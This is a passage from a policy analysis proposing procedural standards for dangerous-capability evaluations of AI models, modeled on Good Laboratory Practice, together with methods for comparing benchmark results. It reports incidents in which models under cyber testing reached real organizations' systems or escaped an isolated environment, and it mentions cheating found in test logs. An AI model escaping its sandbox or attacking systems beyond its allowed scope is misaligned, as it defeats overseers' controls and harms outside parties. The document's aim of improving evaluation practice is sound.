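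## Good Laboratory Practice: rules for how a test is run

Threat models, effort records and confidence intervals are only useful if the testers ran the test they describe. Some toxicology laboratories had not run the tests they described, and governments responded with rules known as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). GLP is a close precedent for a procedural standard because it covers how a laboratory plans, runs, records and reports a safety study, and leaves the choice of test method to other documents.

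### Industrial Bio-Test and the first rules

In the 1970s, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some of the safety studies companies had submitted fell short of acceptable practice, so the agency couldn't always rely on the data. The best-known case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), then the country's largest private testing laboratory, which ran more than a third of the toxicology tests done in private US laboratories.

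A former assistant toxicologist at IBT testified that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged animals, and that dead animals rotted until nobody could examine their tissues. He also said his supervisor made up body weights for periods with no records. Company documents from later lawsuits show that IBT called one Monsanto chemical slightly tumor-causing in a draft report. After Monsanto objected, IBT wrote that the chemical did not appear to cause cancer. Someone who read only the final report would not have known about the lab's conditions, the made-up weights or the changed conclusion.

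The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them then needed lengthy retesting. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) write in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the agency made 235 companies reexamine more than 4,000 tests, and that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

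The FDA published its GLP rules in December 1978. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted international principles in 1981, and the EPA issued rules similar to the FDA's in 1983. The current version of the OECD principles, from 1997, is in the OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998). The principles cover laboratory and field studies of drugs, pesticides, cosmetics, food additives and industrial chemicals, but not trials in patients.

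### Plan, study director and quality assurance

GLP requires a written study plan before work starts, covering the purpose, method, experimental design and any statistics. Preregistering an AI evaluation would do much the same. But GLP also distinguishes an *amendment*, an intended change to the plan that the laboratory must justify, from a *deviation*, an unintended change that must be described and explained. In an AI assessment, raising the token budget halfway through would be an amendment, while a server crash that cut off 40 runs would be a deviation. If the testers sign and date a record of each change, a reader can see which changes they chose to make and whether they already knew the results when they made them.

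One person, the study director, controls the whole study and signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. When several laboratories take part, someone else can direct the work at each site, but the study director remains responsible for the study overall. Under the same rule, a developer that hired one company for its cyber tests and another for its biology tests would have to name one person responsible for both, including any faults in how the contractors set them up.

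Quality assurance staff, who take no part in the study, inspect the work in progress and check that the final report matches the raw data. They sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections. A check like this might have caught the wrong token limit in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 before publication. But these staff report to the laboratory's own management, so they are not independent of the company, and IBT's managers could have appointed people who would do what they were told.

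For that reason GLP also depends on government inspectors. Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency says that OECD countries agreed in 1989 to monitor laboratories by inspecting them and auditing individual studies. They also agreed that they are required to accept foreign data only from countries that have an authority to do this monitoring.

### Identifying the model and the evaluation code

A GLP laboratory must know exactly what it is testing, including the substance's batch number, purity, composition and stability under test conditions. If a company supplies the substance, the company and the laboratory must have a way to verify the substance's identity. For all but short studies, the laboratory keeps a sample of each batch.

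A hash of the file containing a model's weights could serve as the batch number. But an outside evaluator who reaches the model through the developer's interface can't compute the hash, so the developer would have to supply it. The evaluator would also need some assurance that the interface runs that file. The hash doesn't cover the system prompt, the content filters or the software that runs the model, so the evaluator has to record those separately. Keeping a sample would mean storing the tested weights, so that someone could repeat the test after the developer has retired the model.

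Evaluators also need to check that the model is stable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests running a few questions first, comparing the results with published ones and investigating large discrepancies, in case a software bug or a change at the provider has degraded the model.

GLP laboratories must also calibrate their instruments and validate their computer systems. An AI evaluator's main instrument is its evaluation code. The network recommends numbering each version and recording the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code, so that anyone can trace a result to the code that produced it.

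Standard operating procedures cover the routine work that a study plan doesn't spell out, such as labeling samples. Management approves each revision and keeps the old versions. An AI evaluator could write procedures for isolating a test network, switching off content filters, restarting failed runs and searching for cheating. With the old versions on file, someone who found a flaw in a procedure a year later could work out which evaluations it had affected.

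### Logs and the archive

Raw data under GLP are the original observations. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the earlier one readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of raw data is the full log of everything the model received, produced and did in the test environment. If another model graded the answers, evaluators should keep that model's logs too. If they regrade an answer, they should keep the first grade visible.

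The network also asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run. Labeling logs at the time of the run makes it harder to dismiss an alarming final run later as debugging. A dishonest developer could still alter the labels or invent logs, which is probably easier than faking tissue samples. Developers could make this harder by giving an outside party a hash of the logs as soon as the runs finish.

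The laboratory keeps the study plan, raw data, samples, inspection records and final report in an indexed archive for a period that the authorities set. Only authorized staff may enter the archive, and the laboratory records whatever goes in or out. If the laboratory closes and has no legal successor, the archive passes to the company that commissioned the study. Restricted access suits dangerous capability assessments because the logs of a biology test may contain instructions that nobody should publish. An inspector could still read the logs on site.

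### Test environments that reached real systems

GLP laboratories must keep test animals, substances and hazardous projects apart, largely to prevent contamination and mix-ups. Evaluators of AI models need to isolate their tests for similar reasons. A model with unplanned internet access might look up the answers, which would spoil the score, or it might attack someone else's computers.

Several evaluations in 2026 went wrong in the second way. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed that models had gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. According to a commentary, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the organizations hadn't noticed until someone told them.

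OpenAI reported a similar case in an evaluation by Irregular. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one scenario. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

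A regulator could have approved every task in these evaluations without preventing the incidents. The same exercise on a properly closed network would have harmed nobody. The fictional name was part of the task, but a standard operating procedure could require testers to check such names against real domains. The developers could look for past incidents only because they had kept logs. SC Media argues that a customer should be able to find out, months after a test, whether its runs used a faulty configuration. It proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt" with the version, the configuration and the name of whoever approved it. GLP laboratories already keep records of this kind.

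Checking the configuration wouldn't prevent every incident. In a separate case, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown security flaw. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened its internet controls, started monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs evaluations, before resuming most of its work around the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

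A procedural standard could let evaluators decide how much access a test needs, but require them to justify that access, watch the runs as they happen and have someone ready to stop a run.

### Why GLP alone doesn't secure acceptance

OECD countries accept one another's safety data under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system. Before that system existed, a company selling a chemical in several countries might have had to repeat the same animal study for each one. The system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year, according to a 2019 estimate in OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981).

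Under the decision, other countries are only required to accept a study's results if the study followed both GLP and the OECD Test Guidelines, a collection of more than 160 agreed test methods. GLP by itself allows other methods, as long as the study plan identifies them. The equivalent for AI assessments would be a procedural standard combined with a library of prescribed tests. GLP gives regulators reason to believe that the laboratory ran the study as reported, while the guidelines give them reason to think that the study was worth running.

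Even with both, the receiving country only has to accept the study as evidence. It can interpret the results in its own way, and it decides which data companies must provide. Two governments could therefore agree that a study is sound and still disagree about whether to allow the chemical. AI regulators could share evidence in the same way without first agreeing on how much danger is acceptable.

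The OECD has added or updated test guidelines almost every year, and since 2018 a technical committee has been able to do this without going back to the governing council. This record also weakens one objection to prescribed tests, that they go out of date. It is less clear whether AI evaluators could agree on new methods fast enough.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

A long dispute over bisphenol A (BPA) shows what can happen when regulators treat GLP as a sign of good science. Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate plastic and the coatings of food containers, and it can act like estrogen. By 2008 the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had judged it safe at the levels people normally encounter, relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. Hundreds of other studies, from university and government laboratories that mostly didn't follow GLP, had reported harm in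 animals or cells at very low doses.

Myers and colleagues argued that GLP guarantees careful records but doesn't require methods to be sensitive or up to date. One of the GLP studies used a strain of rat that, they wrote, responds to a potent synthetic estrogen only at doses more than 100 times what women take in contraceptive pills. If so, it isn't surprising that the rats show no reaction to a weak estrogen.

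The critics also pointed to the *positive controls*, substances that researchers already expect to produce the effect they are testing for. In two of the GLP studies, the positive control had no effect. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program concluded that these experiments had failed and didn't use them.

Rochelle Tyl, who had directed several of the criticized studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that the National Toxicology Program had itself detected estrogenic effects in the supposedly insensitive rats. She attributed the failed controls to a problem with the original finding rather than with the experiments. She wrote that Frederick vom Saal, one of the critics, had recommended the dose, and that nobody had ever replicated the effect it was supposed to produce.

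Tyl criticized the other studies too. Many used few animals, or injected BPA although people mostly swallow it, and the intestine and liver inactivate more than 95% of a swallowed dose before it reaches the general circulation. Some measured early changes that no one had linked to disease. Larger studies had tried and failed to reproduce the enlarged prostates that vom Saal's laboratory found in mice. She also noted that GLP laboratories face government inspections and penalties and must keep negative results, which academic researchers often don't publish.

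vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, answered that her reply gave further evidence of flaws in her work, especially her data on prostate weight, and that the chemical industry had funded all of her BPA research. They weren't against GLP itself. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, accepted its original aim of making fraud less likely through better records.

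Tyl wrote that GLP provides "assured sensitivity, reliability, and validity". The OECD text doesn't support her on sensitivity. It calls for the laboratory to justify its choice of animal where applicable, but doesn't require the animal to be sensitive enough to reveal the harm. She argues more convincingly that the Test Guidelines provide this assurance, because experts validate each method before regulators adopt it. None of this settles whether low doses of BPA are harmful, and newer methods alone don't make a study reliable.

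The choice of standard affected the official conclusions. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* describes how expert panels with access to essentially the same research reached different conclusions, partly because the FDA and EFSA had set aside nearly 1,000 studies that didn't meet their criteria. The disagreement has continued. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, a commission of the German Research Foundation counted five official guidance values since 2006 that differ by a factor of 250,000. It criticized EFSA's 2023 value for relying on a change in mouse immune cells, because it is unclear how much that change matters for human health.

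An AI regulator could repeat the mistake that Myers and colleagues describe if it considered only assessments that met a procedural standard. It might ignore an independent researcher who got a model to give dangerous help but kept patchy records, and rely instead on a developer's well-documented test that found nothing. It would be safer to require full compliance with the standard from anyone who claims that a capability is absent, and to treat a credible alarming result from any source as a reason to test again.

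### What AI assessments would still need

Tyl defended the lack of positive controls in one of her rat studies by saying that guideline studies don't need them because their methods are already validated. AI evaluators can't yet say this about most tests for dangerous capabilities, so a procedural standard could require a positive control whenever a developer reports that a capability is absent. The testers would run the same setup on a model they know has the skill, such as a password-locked model with its password supplied. If that model also failed, they would have to fix the test before drawing any conclusion. For a skill that no available model has, they could at least check that a human expert can complete the tasks in the same environment.

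Validating the methods themselves would take longer. To validate a new kind of toxicology study, according to Tyl, several laboratories run the protocol on known chemicals, some under code names, and regulators publish the results and a draft guideline. Evaluators could do something similar with models whose abilities they had already established in other ways, without telling the participating teams which model was which. But validation can be slow. In 1996 Congress passed a law calling for new tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 2000, and Myers and colleagues complained in 2008 that the tests still weren't ready. An AI test that took 12 years to validate would probably be outdated before anyone adopted it.

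AI also has no established counterpart to the GLP inspectorates, which can visit a laboratory and audit a study against its raw data. AEF-1 is voluntary, and outside reruns of AI tests check whether a result holds up, not whether the original team did what it reported. An inspector would need access to the logs and enough skill to understand the evaluation code. Without inspections, a laboratory like IBT could still produce flawless paperwork under a standard modeled on GLP.

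Full GLP would be a heavy burden for a small evaluator with four or five days to test a model. The network says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. Records are a reasonable place to start, because software can automatically save the model version, code version and complete logs. Separate quality assurance takes more staff, so a standard could require it first from large developers, which can best afford it and have the most to gain from a low score.

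## Comparing results from different task sets

Even with complete records from two developers, a regulator may not be able to tell whose model is more dangerous. How much that matters depends on what the regulator wants to do:

- understand each result, meaning what the model did, under what conditions, and how that bears on the threat;
- compare the developers' conclusions against a shared danger threshold;
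- rank the models;
- measure the gap between them.

A procedural standard can be enough for readers to understand an assessment. A reader who has the threat model, effort record, baseline and margin of error can judge the assessment even if no other developer has used the same tasks.

Developers also need to share a definition of the threshold if their conclusions are to be comparable. A standard could, for example, define it as helping someone with a basic science degree complete a laboratory step they would otherwise fail. One developer could then run a trial with novices and another could use troubleshooting questions, but both would be answering the same yes-or-no question. Anthropic and OpenAI currently each define their own levels. Defining the threshold doesn't prescribe a test, so a procedural standard could include a shared definition. Readers would still have to check whether each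 test could have detected the capability.

Ranking two models tested on different task sets, or measuring the gap between them, requires some link between the task sets. Rules about conduct and reporting don't create that link, but regulators can often manage without it. If both models exceed the threshold, both need strong safeguards, regardless of which is more capable. A ranking matters more when a developer defends a release by arguing that rival models already have the same capabilities. The size of the gap matters to a government that wants to know how fast capabilities are growing.

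### Linking two task sets through a shared model

Exam boards have long had to compare students who took different papers. One method they can use is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability P of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is higher by 1, and 88% when ability is higher by 2. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, so a score shows how far a model's ability is above or below the difficulty of the questions.

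Suppose model A scores 70% on its developer's task set and model B scores 40% on a different one. Both developers also test the same reference model:

| | Task set A | Task set B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% (log-odds 0) | 20% (log-odds −1.39) |
| Model A | 70% (log-odds 0.85) | Not tested |
| Model B | Not tested | 40% (log-odds −0.41) |
| Lead over the reference model | 0.85 | 0.98 |

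Model B ranks higher despite its lower score. Both models are 20 percentage points ahead of the reference model, but going from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds of success by 2.67, while going from 50% to 70% multiplies them by only 2.33. The Rasch model also predicts the missing scores, about 73% for model B on set A and about 37% for model A on set B.

The difference between the two leads is only 0.13. If each set had 100 questions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.86, and it would take roughly 4,100 questions per set to be 95% confident that B is really ahead. (This treats the four scores as independent.)

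Without the reference model, nobody could rank A and B. Model A's ability is 0.85 above the difficulty of set A, and model B's is 0.41 below the difficulty of set B. If set B is harder than set A by more than 1.25, B is the more capable model. Otherwise, A is at least as capable. The two scores don't show which is the case, and neither more questions nor better documentation would change that. The reference model's scores imply that set B is harder by 1.39.

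The number could also come from a few questions common to both sets, or from a group of people who took both. Experts could estimate the difficulty by reading the questions, but this is risky because the question writers' ratings on GPQA-Diamond only weakly matched how hard the questions were for AI models.

### How the link can fail

The calculation assumes that all the questions in a set are equally difficult. Suppose instead that half of set A is much easier than the reference model's level (by 2 on the log-odds scale) and half is much harder (also by 2). The reference model still scores 50%. But a model now has to be about 1.7 ahead of it, not 0.85, to score 70%, because the reference model already gets most of the easy half right, which leaves little room for improvement there. Model A would then rank well above model B. If developers publish results for each question, an analyst can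 account for this by estimating each question's difficulty separately.

It also assumes that both developers got equally good performance out of the reference model. If better prompts would have raised its score on set B from 20% to 25%, model B's lead would shrink to 0.69 and model A would rank first. A five-point difference is realistic, as the joint tests by government institutes described below show.

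The hardest assumption to meet is that both sets measure the same ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) makes it possible to check this for cyber capabilities, because it reports several models' scores on two cyber tests. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult security puzzles. ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. With GLM-5.2 as the reference model, the leads in log-odds work out as follows:

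| Model | CTF-Archive score | Lead over GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench score | Lead over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | – | 21.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 0.37 | 38.1% | 0.82 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 1.08 | 57.2% | 1.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 1.31 | 40.7% | 0.92 |

If both tests measured a single cyber ability, each model's lead would be about the same on both. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, where the difference could be due to chance, and much worse on ExploitBench, where it almost certainly wasn't. (ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so its log-odds are only approximate.)

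If Anthropic had published only the ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview and OpenAI only the CTF-Archive score for GPT-5.5, linking the two scores through GLM-5.2 would put Mythos Preview ahead by 0.28. Mythos Preview was ahead by 0.67 on ExploitBench and behind by 0.23 on CTF-Archive. The linked figure falls between these two results, which rank the models in opposite orders, and a regulator worried about browser attacks in particular would do better to look at ExploitBench alone.

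Two tests labeled "biology" could differ even more. One might cover designing RNA sequences and the other rescuing a failed cell culture.

### Epoch's common scale

With many models and many tests, analysts don't need one reference model that has been tested on everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had been tested on more than one of them. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the project. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

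Their formula adds a slope to the Rasch model:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and high if the tasks are all about equally difficult. In the worked example, if set B had a slope of 2 and set A a slope of 1, model B's lead of 0.98 would correspond to a capability lead of only 0.49, and A would rank first. Estimating the slope of set B relative to set A requires testing at least two models on both sets, so a single reference model is not enough.

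A computer program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues choose one solution by setting the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

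A gap of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale means little to most readers, so the researchers compared the scale with METR's 50% time horizons. A model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). By their conversion, a gap of 0.14 corresponds to a time horizon about 1.7 times as long, though they call such interpretations fairly speculative.

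Several limits of the method are worse for dangerous capability tests than for ordinary benchmarks:

- It gives each model a single capability number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A model with an unusual gift for virology could have an unremarkable overall number.
- The benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so a model could move up the scale by getting better at algebra.
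- It needs many results per test. Its predictions were good for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but a developer may have run its private biology questions on only five of its own models.
- It overestimates the difficulty of tests on which no model has yet done well, because scores near zero barely change with capability. New tests for the most dangerous skills are likely to be in this position.
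- It uses each benchmark's average score, because results for single questions often aren't public. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice.

The underlying scores also come from testers who used different prompts, tools and computing budgets, and the method can't correct for these differences. Procedural standards would help, because if developers recorded their settings, an analyst could leave out scores from weak elicitation or estimate how much the settings affected the scores.

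Ho and colleagues suggest applying the method to a selected set of benchmarks. CAISI has done something like this for cyber capabilities. On its overall scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but on its separate cyber scale, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. The cyber scale is clearly more useful for a dangerous capability assessment, though the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview suggest that even this scale combines several skills.

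### Who chooses the tests

The choice of tests can change a comparison even when every score is correct. DeepSeek's own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model, put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so it did not dispute that result. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek's report left out, including a private software test and a set of cyber puzzles.

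CAISI's method is close to the Rasch calculation. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and controls token budgets and the software around the models. It converts the abilities into points, with 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, with a 95% margin of 28, and Opus 4.6 got 999, so Opus had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.4 mini got 749, with a margin of 46, which is too close to DeepSeek's score to rank the two confidently. On this scale, models A and B in the worked example would differ by only 23 points.

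CAISI's selection isn't neutral either. It gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so four-fifths of the overall figure isn't directly related to hacking. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the cyber puzzles and estimated the full score of 32% from those. But it committed to its selection before seeing the results and published the weight it gave each field. A procedural standard could require the same of any developer that claims its model is no more capable than a rival's. The developer would name the comparison tests in advance and report all of them.

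### Choosing an anchor

An *anchor* is something two assessments share that lets a reader put their results on one scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual anchors in educational testing as common questions or common examinees. Reference models can serve as the common examinees in AI assessments. They are unusually practical anchors because a model can answer every question in every set, whereas few people will sit every version of an exam.

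A reference model also lets developers keep their tasks secret. Each developer runs the model on its own private task set and publishes only the score. An open-weight model is the obvious choice, since anyone can download it and nobody can withdraw or quietly update the downloaded copies. The developers would still have to agree on which version to use and how to run it.

The reference model has to score in the middle range on both sets. On one of CAISI's math tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, and near the top a couple of lucky answers can move a model a long way along the scale. The same problem occurs near 0%. A standard would therefore need two or three reference models of different strengths, which would also help in estimating slopes. As models improve, the standard could add a stronger reference model and keep the old ones for a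 while, so that new results remain linked to earlier ones. CAISI similarly includes results from older benchmarks in its calculations.

A set of common tasks is simpler because readers can compare the models directly, but it has to be fairly large to be useful. If two models each solve about half of 30 common tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 25 percentage points. With 200 tasks, it is about 10. The developers' own tasks can't make this comparison more precise unless other models have taken them too, because one model's results alone don't show how hard the tasks are.

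Common tasks have some of the disadvantages of a prescribed test, because they leak, become too easy, and give developers a reason to train for them. The Virology Capabilities Test could provide common tasks in biology if all developers used the same one of its two versions.

Human experts are the most meaningful anchor for judging danger, because many threat models depend on whether an AI model can replace an expert. But they are a poor anchor for ranking models, since two developers will rarely hire the same people and one group may be better than the other. The groups are also small. In the earlier example, 12 experts averaged 62%, which could put them anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 on the log-odds scale. That uncertainty alone is much larger than the difference between models A and B.

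Results could also be compared by how long the tasks take people. If model A completes half of the two-hour tasks in one set and model B completes half of the four-hour tasks in another, B looks more capable, and the developers needn't share any tasks or models. METR and AISI already use this approach for software and cyber tasks. But four hours of searching a program for flaws and four hours of writing routine code aren't equally hard for an AI model. When Ho and colleagues tested how well models' scores on single benchmarks predicted their time horizons, the median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was only 0.62. In biology, much of the time may be spent waiting for cells to grow, which has little to do with difficulty.

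For most dangerous capability tests, reference models are probably the best anchor, with an expert baseline to show what the scores mean. Each developer would need to run a few extra models, which is cheap compared with recruiting a new group of experts.

### What governments found when they tested together

Government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tried running the same tests on the same models. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, held in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. All three teams included eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step.

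Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in token limits and in how the software extracted the model's final answers. Singapore's score for the same, unchanged model then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. That is an increase of about 1.05 in log-odds, which is larger than either model's lead over the reference model in the worked example.

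On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 82.7 when the United States optimized its prompt and asked the model to reason first. None of these scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to what the model can do, and the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get.

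A second exercise, described in the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), tested whether results change with the language of the test. The third and largest exercise covered AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report that teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and on InterCode, which has 79 easier tasks. The teams gave each model ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time.

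The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the teams examined. Changing the prompt or removing single tools had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. This suggests that some differences in procedure matter much less than differences in tasks, so common procedures may not be enough to make results comparable. But the evidence is limited. The teams tried only two alternative prompts, their margins of error were wide, and AISI's later work with stronger models found large gains from higher token limits.

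Seah and colleagues found that temperature mattered for only one of the two models, but they name Model E in their statistical analysis and Model F in their list of key findings. They conclude that evaluators should tune such settings separately for each model, using quick trials on a few representative tasks.

Using the same settings also didn't guarantee that the models were tested under the same conditions. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode runs and 13% of Model E's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores, possibly by different amounts for each model.

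### Constant scoring and variable prompts

These results fit the rule from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that scoring should always stay the same, while prompts and settings may vary to bring out what each model can do. CAISI followed this approach when it ran its math tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the model's developer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. UK AISI expects agreement on such practices to make evaluations more comparable (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

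The third exercise shows why scoring needs to stay constant. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. The rule for combining attempts determines whether those 45 count as fully or partly solved, so two developers could report very different scores from the same logs. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models graded agents' behavior. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and both were more lenient than the humans for most languages.

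Developers who use different tasks can't share an answer key or a rubric, but they can share rules for combining attempts and for counting refusals, cheating and broken runs. They can also use the same method to check their automated graders against human graders. Each developer can score the reference model with the same grader as its own model. If that grader scores slightly too high, it will raise both scores, and much of the error will cancel out of the difference between them.

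Prompting is harder to handle, because "best effort for each model" has to apply to the reference model too. A developer knows its own model well and may put much less work into someone else's, which would exaggerate its own model's lead. A developer that wants its model to look harmless has the opposite incentive. A standard could avoid both problems by having one outside evaluator work out good settings for each reference model, publish them, and run that model on every developer's task set.

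## External checks on documented results

An outside evaluator that runs a reference model on a developer's private tasks could also run the developer's own model on them and see whether the reported score holds up. A rerun like this is one of four kinds of check, which differ in how much of the original work the outsider repeats:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Tests that don't fit the threat model, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Anything that happened differently from the description |
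| Reanalyzing the logs | Grading errors, broken tools, cheating, runs missing from the score | What better prompts or a larger budget would have achieved, and logs that someone invented or deleted |
| Rerunning the same tasks on the same model | Wrong or invented scores, results that depend on one particular setting | Faults in the tasks, because the rerun repeats them |
| Testing the same claim with new tasks | Conclusions that hold only for the developer's tasks | Whether the developer reported its own score correctly |

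The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes two ways of reading a report. In a methodology review, experts ask whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises require real attacking skills or just puzzle-solving. In a holistic review, they follow the argument from the results to the conclusion and look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Neither review would reveal that a tool crashed during the test, because the documents describe what the developer meant to do.

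A developer's logs can reveal testing flaws that rerunning the test would miss. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 45 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that a broken tool affected 20 of the 55 failed attempts. With a working tool, the model might have solved anywhere from 45 to 65. An outsider who reran the test with the same broken tool would get about 45 again and confirm the score. CAISI found cheating by reviewing records of its own past tests, and an outsider with a developer's logs could do the same without access to the model.

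Of these checks, only a rerun directly tests whether the developer's score is repeatable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reruns often expose mistakes in the original setup or show that small changes to the prompt affect the result. But chance makes reruns hard to judge. In the earlier example of 33 questions with evenly spread difficulty, if the developer and the outsider each run the test once, chance alone can put their scores up to 20 points apart (at the 95% level). With ten runs each, the limit is about six points. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on the number of runs and on how large a gap counts as a failure to reproduce.

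Outside evaluators can use new tasks to check a developer's conclusion rather than its score. If a developer claims that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills and an outsider shows with other questions that the model has them, the claim is wrong even if the developer reported its own test perfectly. If the outsider also finds no such skills, that is better evidence for the claim than reproducing the developer's score, because two different tests are less likely to share a flaw. A difference in scores alone means much less, since one set of tasks may be harder.

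### What gets in the way of a rerun

To rerun a test, an outsider needs full documentation, from the exact prompts to the grading rubric, and nearly the same model. The Forum concedes that this is often hard to achieve.

Private tasks can make a documented result hard for outsiders to check. A developer that hands over its question set risks a leak, which would make the questions much less useful. Evaluators have the same worry about developers. SecureBio shares some tasks with nobody and compares models' scores on those with their scores on its other tasks, since a large mismatch could mean that a developer has trained on the questions. It also withholds the solutions to its other private tasks and reports only summary statistics. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent a developer that doubts SecureBio's result from repeating the test. A government institute that both sides trusted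 could hold the tasks and settle such a dispute.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that developers may change a model significantly in the last weeks before release, so outsiders may test a version that the public never gets. To replicate a result independently, outsiders also need access to the version that was tested after the developer has replaced it.

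Developers often regard their scaffolding as a trade secret. They could let an outsider run it on the developer's servers without seeing the code. The outsider could then confirm that the score is repeatable, but couldn't tell whether the scaffolding had limited the model's performance.

Other industries already handle dangerous documents, which makes hazardous content less of a problem for external checks. Charnock and colleagues suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises, staff screening, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. These measures take staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

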